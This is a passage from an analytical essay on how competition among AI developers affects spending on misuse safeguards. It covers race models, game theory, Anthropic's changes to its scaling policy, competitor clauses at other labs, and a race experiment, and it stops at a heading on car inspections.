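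Delaying a release can also cost a developer more than computing does. Before release, a developer may need to test a new model for dangerous abilities, attack its safeguards and fix what it finds. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that the Chinese company Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages. Suppose a new model would earn an extra $3 million a day until a rival matched it 100 days later. If a two-week review delayed the launch but not the rival, it would cost $42 million, about four times the yearly cost of the 1% classifier for the developer with the $1 billion computing bill. The developer could reduce this loss by running the review alongside other launch preparations, but not by making the classifier faster.

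Anthropic also raises a concern about longer pauses in its policy. It argues that if one developer stopped to build protections while others kept going, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that this had not yet happened, and the argument suits a company that wants to keep releasing models. But what a developer loses by pausing does depend on what its rivals do. In the $42 million example, if the rival also had to wait two weeks, the developer would keep its 100-day lead and would mainly lose income by starting two weeks later.

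## How rivalry shifts spending from safety to speed

The argument's third premise is that rivals gain when a cautious developer holds back. Bengio and colleagues give the standard example of a company that delays a release for extra testing and loses market share to less careful competitors. How much it loses depends on the market. Competitive pressure is how much a firm's chance of winning a market rises with each extra dollar it spends on winning, while its rivals' spending stays the same. The pressure is zero in a lottery, because extra effort doesn't change the odds. It is close to zero for a firm so far ahead or behind that a little more effort would not matter. It is highest when rivals are level and a small improvement can decide the result.

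Suppose two evenly matched developers compete for business worth $2 billion, and $10 million of extra research would raise one developer's chance of winning it from 50% to 51%. The research is worth $20 million to that developer. The safeguard in the earlier worked example also cost $10 million but saved its developer only $2.5 million, so a developer that could fund only one of them would choose the research. If its rival did the same, each would again have a 50% chance of winning, and neither would have the safeguard. If the research raised the chance of winning by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth $2 million, and the safeguard would be the slightly better choice.

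Economists and philosophers have built formal models of races between AI developers. Most concern a race to build a very powerful AI that could ruin everyone, including its developer. Misuse often leaves the developer unharmed, so some of the results apply only partly to misuse.

### Cutting corners to win

Later models often build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c − s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.

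A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. A team that loses to a successful rival gets *1 − e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The parameter *μ* sets how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. When *μ* is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

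Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability *1/n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *e × s* to the team, so it gains *εes/μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability *1/n*, and in those cases it now faces an extra risk *ε*, which costs it *ε/n*. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

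*s = μ / (e × n)*

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. The result is an equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams take full precautions and there is no risk of disaster. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of disaster. If the five teams are half as hostile to one another (*e* = 0.5), they choose 0.8 and the chance falls to 20%.

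Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same *μ* and *e*, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33% if each team learns its own capability, and to 42% if both teams learn both capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind reduces safety to stay ahead.

Adding more teams can make a race safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of many teams is rarely weak. At *μ* = 10 and full enmity, the formulas give a 1.3% chance of disaster with two teams and 0.5% with five.

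In this model, even the smallest lead guarantees winning the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck and find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more to the outcome. They also find that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, but harder when they learn they are close. The calming effect can be the stronger one when small leads matter less. Public scores and rankings of AI models therefore do not necessarily make the race worse.

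### More firms and a fixed budget

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a disaster the paper calls doom. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

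The model also has a critical number of firms, above which AGI becomes so dangerous that a firm expects to lose rather than profit by achieving it. The firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that doom would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win.

Suppose ten equal firms are racing to build AGI, which has a 50% chance of ending in disaster whoever builds it. The winner gains $100 billion if it goes well, and every firm loses $120 billion if it goes badly. The winner therefore expects to lose $10 billion, while a firm that drops out as the other nine continue expects to lose $60 billion. Staying in gives that firm a one-in-ten chance of a prize worth $50 billion on average, which reduces its expected loss to $55 billion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds similar behavior in a model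 of investment under uncertainty and calls the conditions that produce it the "suicide region."

In the model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, because they spend some of the extra resources on precautions, but more dangerous if the number is above it. Limits on computing power could therefore backfire in a market with only a few developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments to go slowly and a cautious public AI project can each help in some circumstances. A commitment helps if rivals also slow down in response. Firms in the model also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone frees each of them from having to keep up.

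### Separating the contest from the shared danger

Two forces speed up a race between AI labs. A lab can take business from its rivals by being early, and it ignores the danger that its speed creates for them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each force contributes. Its model covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs divide their computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customer service. Going slower gives safety research time to catch up. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three.

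Gan asks how much danger a month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it, and calls this amount the hurdle. The measure of danger is cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk from each month. If a common rule delays every lab equally, nobody's chance of winning changes. The only cost is that profits arrive a month later, so the hurdle equals the monthly discount rate *r*. For a lab that chooses its own speed, the hurdle is

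*N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *κ* measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π* is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner. A lab that arrives a month earlier gains *r* from earlier profits and *κ(N − 1)π/N* from better odds. It weighs these gains against only one *N*th of the danger that its speed creates for the industry. Gan calls the part it ignores the hazard externality. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the formula, whose second term comes from competition for the winner's share.

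With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, *κ* of 0.075 and half of the value going to the winner, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The results for the four cases are below.

| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race but count all the danger they add | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
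| Labs choose separately, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets every lab's share | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The contest's share of that drop depends on whether it is removed before or after the hazard externality. Removing the contest first lowers the chance by 63 points, or 91% of the total. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for the remaining 39% of the drop. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it adds is three times as willing to take risks for the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the drop. This average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe in a race starts at 25% instead of 75%.

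Gan presents these figures as illustrations. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured *κ*, the strength of the contest. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing on capability research, then chose the value of *κ* that made them do so. The results therefore show how strong a contest would have to be to produce such a race, given the other assumptions.

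In the model, restraint by one lab lowers the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one lab cuts its capability research to the share of computing the rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound every lab. Adding labs speeds up the race. Two labs would put 11% of their computing into capability research, while four would put in 95%, the most the model allows.

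Open source slows the labs to the pace that a common rule would set. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the race would end. Each lab's research would also advance the whole industry equally, so a lab would weigh all the danger it added against the full benefit of arriving sooner. Gan cautions that real releases come late and leave out some research, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

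Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which leading AI companies accepted safety audits but no limit on speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race. If audits led every lab to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing, the labs would respond to the lower danger by going faster, putting 75% of their computing into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if the labs did the same safety research under a common rule on speed.

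### When firms can hold back together

The labs in Gan's model choose one speed and keep to it, but the two firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike, at rate *λ*, only while the more advanced firm is beyond what safety knowledge can handle. A firm's profit rises at rate *α* with its own progress and falls at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's.

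The firms can race at top speed, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. In the simplest version, *λ* is constant, and whether pacing can last depends on two cutoffs:

*(1 − g) × (α − β)* and *(1 − g) × α*

Below the first cutoff, firms that start level cannot sustain pacing, because the extra profit from racing is worth the risk. Above the second cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium. Permanent racing is not, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the cutoffs, pacing and permanent racing are both equilibria. The two firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing just loses its lead.

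Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at 40% a year, its rival's progress lowers it at 30% a year, and safety advances at half of top speed. Racing is then the only stable outcome if disasters occur at a rate below 5% a year. Above 5%, pacing can last, and above 20%, permanent racing is no longer stable. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth while waiting for safety.

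Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. With the same numbers and future profits discounted at 15% a year, the formulas imply that pacing at a disaster rate of 10% could continue even if firms could hide their progress for more than three years. At 6%, it would break down if they could hide their progress for more than about eight months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track unreleased models could help firms trust each other to go slowly.

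### A rival in the worked example

Suppose that the $10 million safeguard in the earlier worked example, which prevents $50 million of expected harm to outsiders each year, also drives away customers, so that the developer loses $30 million of profit to a rival. The safeguard then costs the developer $40 million in total. A developer that cares only about profit would buy it only if it had to bear more than 80% of the harm, compared with 20% without a rival.

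Most of the extra $30 million is a transfer from one company's shareholders to another's rather than a loss to society, and the customers still get a product. Society loses something if the rival's product suits them less well, and more if the people who switch include criminals who do the same damage with the rival's model. Otherwise, the safeguard still prevents $50 million of harm for about $10 million. If a rule made both companies adopt it, customers would have no reason to switch, and the safeguard would again be worth its cost to a developer that bore only 20% of the harm.

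But competition encourages safety when customers want the safeguard for themselves, as Tsoy's travel agencies do. A developer that adopts it can then take the $30 million in business from its rivals.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) takes this view, arguing that under the conditions it sets out, the only equilibrium is for everyone to accelerate, although joint restraint would leave all of them better off. It also acknowledges that the outcomes of formal race models depend on their parameters.

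Critics reply that when the danger is great enough, the race is a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. Suppose that winning the race is worth *W*, that ruin costs *D*, and that whoever builds the AI causes ruin with probability *p*. A firm whose rival has stopped gets nothing if it stops too. If it continues alone, it can expect

*(1 − p) × W − p × D*

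This is negative when *p* is greater than *W / (W + D)*. If ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, a firm would rather both firms stop once the chance of ruin exceeds 10%. But if its rival keeps going, the firm faces the danger anyway and does better by racing. Both firms stopping and both firms racing are then equilibria.

How a firm responds to its rival can depend on the level of risk. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot start developing again once they stop. When risk is low, each firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. When risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does, so both can keep racing until disaster strikes if neither trusts the other to stop.

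Two AI executives have said they would prefer joint restraint. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but added that such an agreement would be hard to enforce. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer joint restraint, so these answers do not settle whether the companies are in one. We would need to know whether either company would secretly continue after its rivals had stopped. If so, an agreement would need penalties; otherwise, the companies would mainly need a way to check that everyone has stopped.

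Misuse can produce a different game. Suppose two developers face the choice in the worked example, and each pays only for harm done with its own model. The table shows the change in one developer's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, relative to when neither adopts the safeguard.

| Share of the harm the developer bears | Both adopt | It adopts alone | Only its rival adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
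| 5% | −7.5 | −37.5 | +30 |
| 30% | +5 | −25 | +30 |
| 90% | +35 | +5 | +30 |

With a 30% share, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by refusing the safeguard, but both would gain if both adopted it. With a 90% share, each adopts it whatever the other does. With a 5% share, both developers prefer that neither adopts it, which game theorists call a deadlock, and only the public loses. Developers in a deadlock would not agree to a common safeguard even if they trusted each other, unless they cared about more than profit.

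*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which two players who always choose safe development earn 59 points each on average. Two who always choose unsafe development earn 68 points, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster. Joint safety therefore earns more only when the chance of disaster is above about 13%. A higher risk can thus turn the game from a deadlock, in which both players do better by being unsafe, into a dilemma, in which both would do better by being safe but each is tempted not to be.

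A scenario in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models, applies the prisoner's dilemma to misuse. Two companies are negotiating a joint standard that would include identity checks and limits on use. The company that loosens its safeguards alone does best, because it picks up lucrative customers while its rival keeps many criminals out. If both loosen them, both do worse than if they had stayed strict, because serious incidents could bring heavy regulation or bans. The scenario is invented, but it suggests that a penalty for misuse that falls on the whole industry could move developers out of a deadlock.

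### How much is it worth to be first?

Labs race to be first only if the reward for being first is large. In Gan's model, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. If a head start counted for half as much, the labs in the model would put 8% of their computing into capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49% instead of 75%. As of late 2026, there is some reason to doubt that leads last. An open-weight model like Kimi K3.1 Pro can almost match Claude Opus 5.5 at coding, and customers can switch to a later model if it is better or cheaper.

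Competitive pressure remains even when a lead is short-lived. When several models are nearly as good as one another, a small difference in price or convenience can decide which one a customer uses. The security engineer who left Claude for GLM 5.3 needed a model that would finish the job, whichever company had released one first. A weak first-mover advantage therefore reduces the pressure to skip testing before a launch, but it does little to reduce the pressure to weaken safeguards that annoy customers every day. It may even increase that pressure, because a developer with no lasting lead has less to keep its customers from leaving.

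Developers also act on their beliefs about the race, and they may overestimate the reward. *The Tragedy of Productivity* suggests one reason: a company may see losing its market as certain and immediate, and a disaster as only possible and distant. A RAND model of competition between countries likewise weighs the perceived benefits of moving first against perceived risks, which include non-experts using AI to make weapons of mass destruction. It suggests that incentives will continue to favor faster development.

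### Which results apply to misuse

In these models, a disaster usually ruins the developer, and fear of ruin limits how much safety each firm gives up. But a fraud or cyberattack carried out with a developer's AI may do the developer very little harm. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team stops cutting corners when the added risk to its own prize outweighs its better odds of winning, so it would cut more corners if a disaster took away only a small part of the prize.

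The same problem makes voluntary pacing much harder. In the example with cutoffs of 5% and 20% a year, suppose that each misuse disaster had only a one-in-twenty chance of ending the firms' profits. Pacing could then last only if disasters struck at least about once a year. Fudenberg and Koh leave out losses to society, but note that firms that took those losses into account would find pacing easier.

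The result that firms race even when they expect winning to leave them worse off is less relevant, because a developer that passes most of the harm to outsiders can expect to make money from a race that is bad for everyone else.

The contest for customers applies to misuse too, because a developer can lose a sale to a rival whether the safeguard it paid for prevents a rogue AI or a scam. Competition for a limited budget also applies, at least to safeguards that need many staff or long tests, but it matters much less for a classifier that adds 1% to computing costs. A developer can also run such a classifier without slowing its research, whereas in Gan's model the main way to reduce danger is to go slower.

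Safety audits may reduce misuse more than Gan's result for the White House accord suggests. In Gan's model, better safety makes labs less afraid of catastrophe, so they use some of the gain to go faster. A developer that never feared misuse much would have less reason to speed up when its safeguards improve.

In Gan's model, open-sourcing findings removes more competitive pressure than any other policy because it eliminates a lab's head start. This slows the race toward a catastrophe that threatens every lab, but it could make misuse easier. Published findings could help more companies build models that criminals might use. Developers who also publish their models' weights give up most of their safeguards against misuse.

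## The argument that a rival would release it anyway

Even a developer that cares about the victims of misuse may adopt fewer safeguards if it accepts the argument's fourth premise, that restraint by one firm removes only part of the danger. According to the argument, if a developer withholds a model or adds a strict safeguard, would-be misusers will get the same help from a rival. The harm will happen anyway, and the developer will lose sales and some of its influence over the rest of the industry. The argument concludes that the developer may as well release the model, because only the harm that the release adds should count against releasing it.

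This argument combines three claims: that misusers will switch to a rival's model, that a cautious developer loses influence if it falls behind, and that only the added risk matters. Any of them can be true without the others.

### Will misusers switch?

Let *d* be the share of the blocked harm that people go on to do with another model. Then

*harm prevented = (1 − d) × harm blocked*

The safeguard in the worked example costs $10 million a year and blocks $50 million of expected harm. If half of that harm happens anyway, the safeguard still prevents $25 million, which is more than it costs. It stops being worthwhile for society only when *d* exceeds 80%.

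Even if most misusers switch, *d* can be fairly low, because the second model may be less useful to them. If 80% of them switch but succeed half as often, *d* is 40% and the safeguard prevents $30 million of harm. Even if every misuser eventually switches, the safeguard prevents $25 million of harm in the first half of the year if no rival can match the model for six months.

The premise matters more when the developer's lost customers are counted. When the example includes a rival, the safeguard also costs the developer $30 million in lost profit, bringing the total to $40 million. A developer that valued outsiders' losses as highly as its own profit would pay $40 million to prevent $50 million of harm, but not to prevent $25 million. It would therefore reject a safeguard that is still good for society, since most of the $30 million goes to the rival. In Gan's race model, too, restraint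 by one lab achieves much less than a common rule.

Nobody knows *d* precisely, and it surely varies by type of misuse. It is probably high for ordinary cyberattacks, since attackers already rely on open models and resold access. Someone who finds Kimi K3.1 Pro too weak at hacking can download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which is better at it. For biological weapons, *d* is probably lower as long as the most capable models come from a few companies that all screen for such requests.

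### Does falling behind cost influence?

Anthropic has made the claim about influence most fully. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, describes a "Race to the Top," in which a careful company publishes safety techniques that others can copy and attracts staff whom others want. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but acknowledges that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field.

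There is good evidence that one developer can influence others. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI, reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that 11 companies besides Anthropic now have one. But Anthropic did not need to be ahead to set this example, since OpenAI had the strongest model in 2023.

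Restraint can also influence others. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had paused, it would have credibly signaled that it took the risks seriously, which could have spurred others to act.

A developer could also cite the need to keep its influence as a reason to reject almost any safeguard that loses customers, since losing customers means losing some influence. This argument is more convincing against a long pause than against a classifier that adds 1% to computing costs. In either case, the developer would have to show how much ground it would lose to rivals and what good it would do with the influence it kept.

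### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Measuring it makes sense for a single decision, because a developer that withholds its model prevents little harm if attackers can already download an equally capable one.

When every developer reasons this way, they fail to prevent harm that they could prevent together. Suppose two developers can each adopt the $10 million safeguard, and every misuser whom one blocks would switch to the other. A developer that adopts it alone spends $10 million and prevents no harm, but if both adopt it, they spend $20 million in total and prevent $100 million of harm. Each can truthfully say that its safeguard would make no difference unless the other had one too, so neither adopts it.

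Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems." In the example, the rival's risk is unavoidable only for the first developer. The rival could remove it for $10 million, but it sees the first developer's risk as unavoidable too.

### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic's 2023 policy set capability thresholds and the safeguards a model would need once it crossed them. The policy implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

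The commitment always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain that in 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

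Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the pause commitment. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons as its own commitments. It moved tougher security measures against state-backed hackers stealing a model's weights to the industry recommendations, and wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

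Anthropic said it eased its safety restrictions mainly because, if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic (2026) also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and tests that often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It added that no company could currently achieve the highest level of security in a RAND study.

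The same announcement contains some evidence against the fourth premise. Anthropic reported that in May 2025 it had introduced its stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons on its own, at reasonable cost. It also said the old policy had led it to build better classifiers. Its case for waiting on rivals therefore concerns future safeguards that it expects to be much more expensive.

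### Reactions to the change

Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy reversed the starting point. Previously, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its rivals were lax. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, because it now defaults to the weaker safeguards instead of the stronger ones.

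They disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought that keeping the exception would tempt it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They would rather the company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would not keep. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also think that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals. They add that if the problem is one of collective action, then by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

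A coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, was harsher. It published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it "has quietly weakened its safety pledges," and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company."

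The statement does not identify the pledges. If the pause commitment is one of them, "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced the change and published its reasons. The signatories' broader complaint is that Anthropic warns of AI that could improve itself and escape human control, yet races to build it first. This directly challenges the claim about influence, since Anthropic justifies staying near the front by the good it can do there. The signatories probably disagree about what the company should do instead, since they include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants to halt the race, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development.

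### Anthropic's current policy

Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the newest listed when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2. An appendix describes three situations in which Anthropic's safeguards depend on its competitors. The descriptions of these situations have not changed since version 3.0.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
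| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises leave a gap. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors that are about as advanced as it is, and one of them is careless. Anthropic is not in the lead, so the first promise does not apply. The careless competitor cannot make a strong argument for safety, so the second does not apply either. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, even though three of its four competitors are careful.

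The policy does leave Anthropic free to pause in any circumstances, and Anthropic made this clearer in version 3.1 after readers raised the point. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company used that freedom in November 2026 to suspend the general release of new frontier models.

The first two promises also have little to do with most misuse. A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. A model could be very useful to hackers long before it met either condition. The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for cyberattacks, which earlier versions kept under assessment. Only the third promise could readily apply to an ordinary misuse safeguard,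 such as a better classifier at another company.

Anthropic may now have reached the level at which the first two promises matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 stock-market filing in which the company determined, based on what it expects from future models, that it had met the automated-research threshold. If so, whether it must delay depends largely on what it believes about its competitors.

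### Competitor clauses at other companies

Other developers had tied their safeguards to their rivals' behavior before Anthropic rewrote its policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm the release and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

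Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 presented its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The clause gave the company more discretion than OpenAI's did, because it lacked OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, a model reached the highest risk level only if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. Once a rival had released a model that could do the same, Meta could argue that its own no longer met this condition.

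The companies' policies would allow different responses if a competitor released a model that had no safeguards and could help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI's 2025 framework would have let it weaken its protections, but not to the competitor's level. Google DeepMind's framework set no such limit, and Meta could have put its own model in a lower risk category. Anthropic's current policy commits it to keeping its existing biological protections whatever the competitor does.

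### How standards can sink

A developer that uses such a clause has to judge its rivals, and it has a financial interest in what it concludes. In the worked example, suppose half of the blocked harm would happen anyway, but the developer believes the figure is 90%. The developer would drop the safeguard, expecting it to prevent only $5 million of harm when it would prevent $25 million.

Honest developers can make this mistake too. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of its three situations applies. Even a company's own models can be hard to judge, and it usually has much less information about a rival's. METR, which evaluates AI models, drew on extensive private data from Anthropic for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but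 found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

Standards can also fall when every judgment is correct, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose two developers take turns releasing models, and each allows itself to add up to 5% to the existing risk. After 20 releases, the risk could be 2.65 times what it was at the start. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival would keep it from leading such a decline, but it could still lower its standards most of the way to those of a careless rival.

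One remedy is a fixed baseline. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can replace a rare expert whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic judges what the team would need by imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a rival's later release cannot make the threshold harder to reach.

Anthropic can still cite its rivals when it decides whether to release a model that has crossed the threshold. If its argument about rivals plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must both approve the report containing that argument. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model's risk is significant in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

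## Evidence from experiments and other industries

Researchers can't directly test whether safeguards would improve if fewer companies built AI, so they have put people in simulated races and studied fields where some firms or teams face more rivals than others. A good test of the argument about misuse would compare different levels of competition, measure how careful people are, and look at harm to outsiders. A study of car inspections in New York comes closest to doing all three.

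### A race between pairs of players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han paired people recruited online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points in that round, with 2.4 against a safe opponent compared with 1 for playing safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and about nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

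Unsafe choices carried a risk of a setback that would wipe out the player's earnings from the game. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, but the data supported none of them. Players were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Players who avoided risk in a separate gambling task were not significantly less likely to choose unsafe development. Players in the 10% group, which Domingos and Han added later, did not differ significantly from the others after the first round.

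The size of the prize may explain why the level of risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, one unsafe choice is enough to win. A player who makes that choice can expect about 103 points if the maximum risk is 60% and 99 if it is 90%, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout.

Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made an unsafe choice. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

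The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round. The same estimates imply that being ahead slightly raised the odds of another unsafe choice for a player who had just made one against a safe opponent. Players who were behind may also have chosen unsafe development out of calculation rather than fear. Setbacks hit only players who won or tied, so someone who was sure to lose could collect the higher payments for unsafe development at no risk.

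The experiment cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because every player had one opponent and competed for the same prize, leaving no group with less competition for comparison. The players' risks also fell only on themselves, whereas misuse mostly harms outsiders. The most relevant finding for AI companies is that players tended to match an opponent's unsafe choice, much as competitor clauses let developers match a careless rival. But this correlation does not show that the opponent's choice caused the player's, because each player's earlier choices also influenced the opponent.

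### Car inspections in New York

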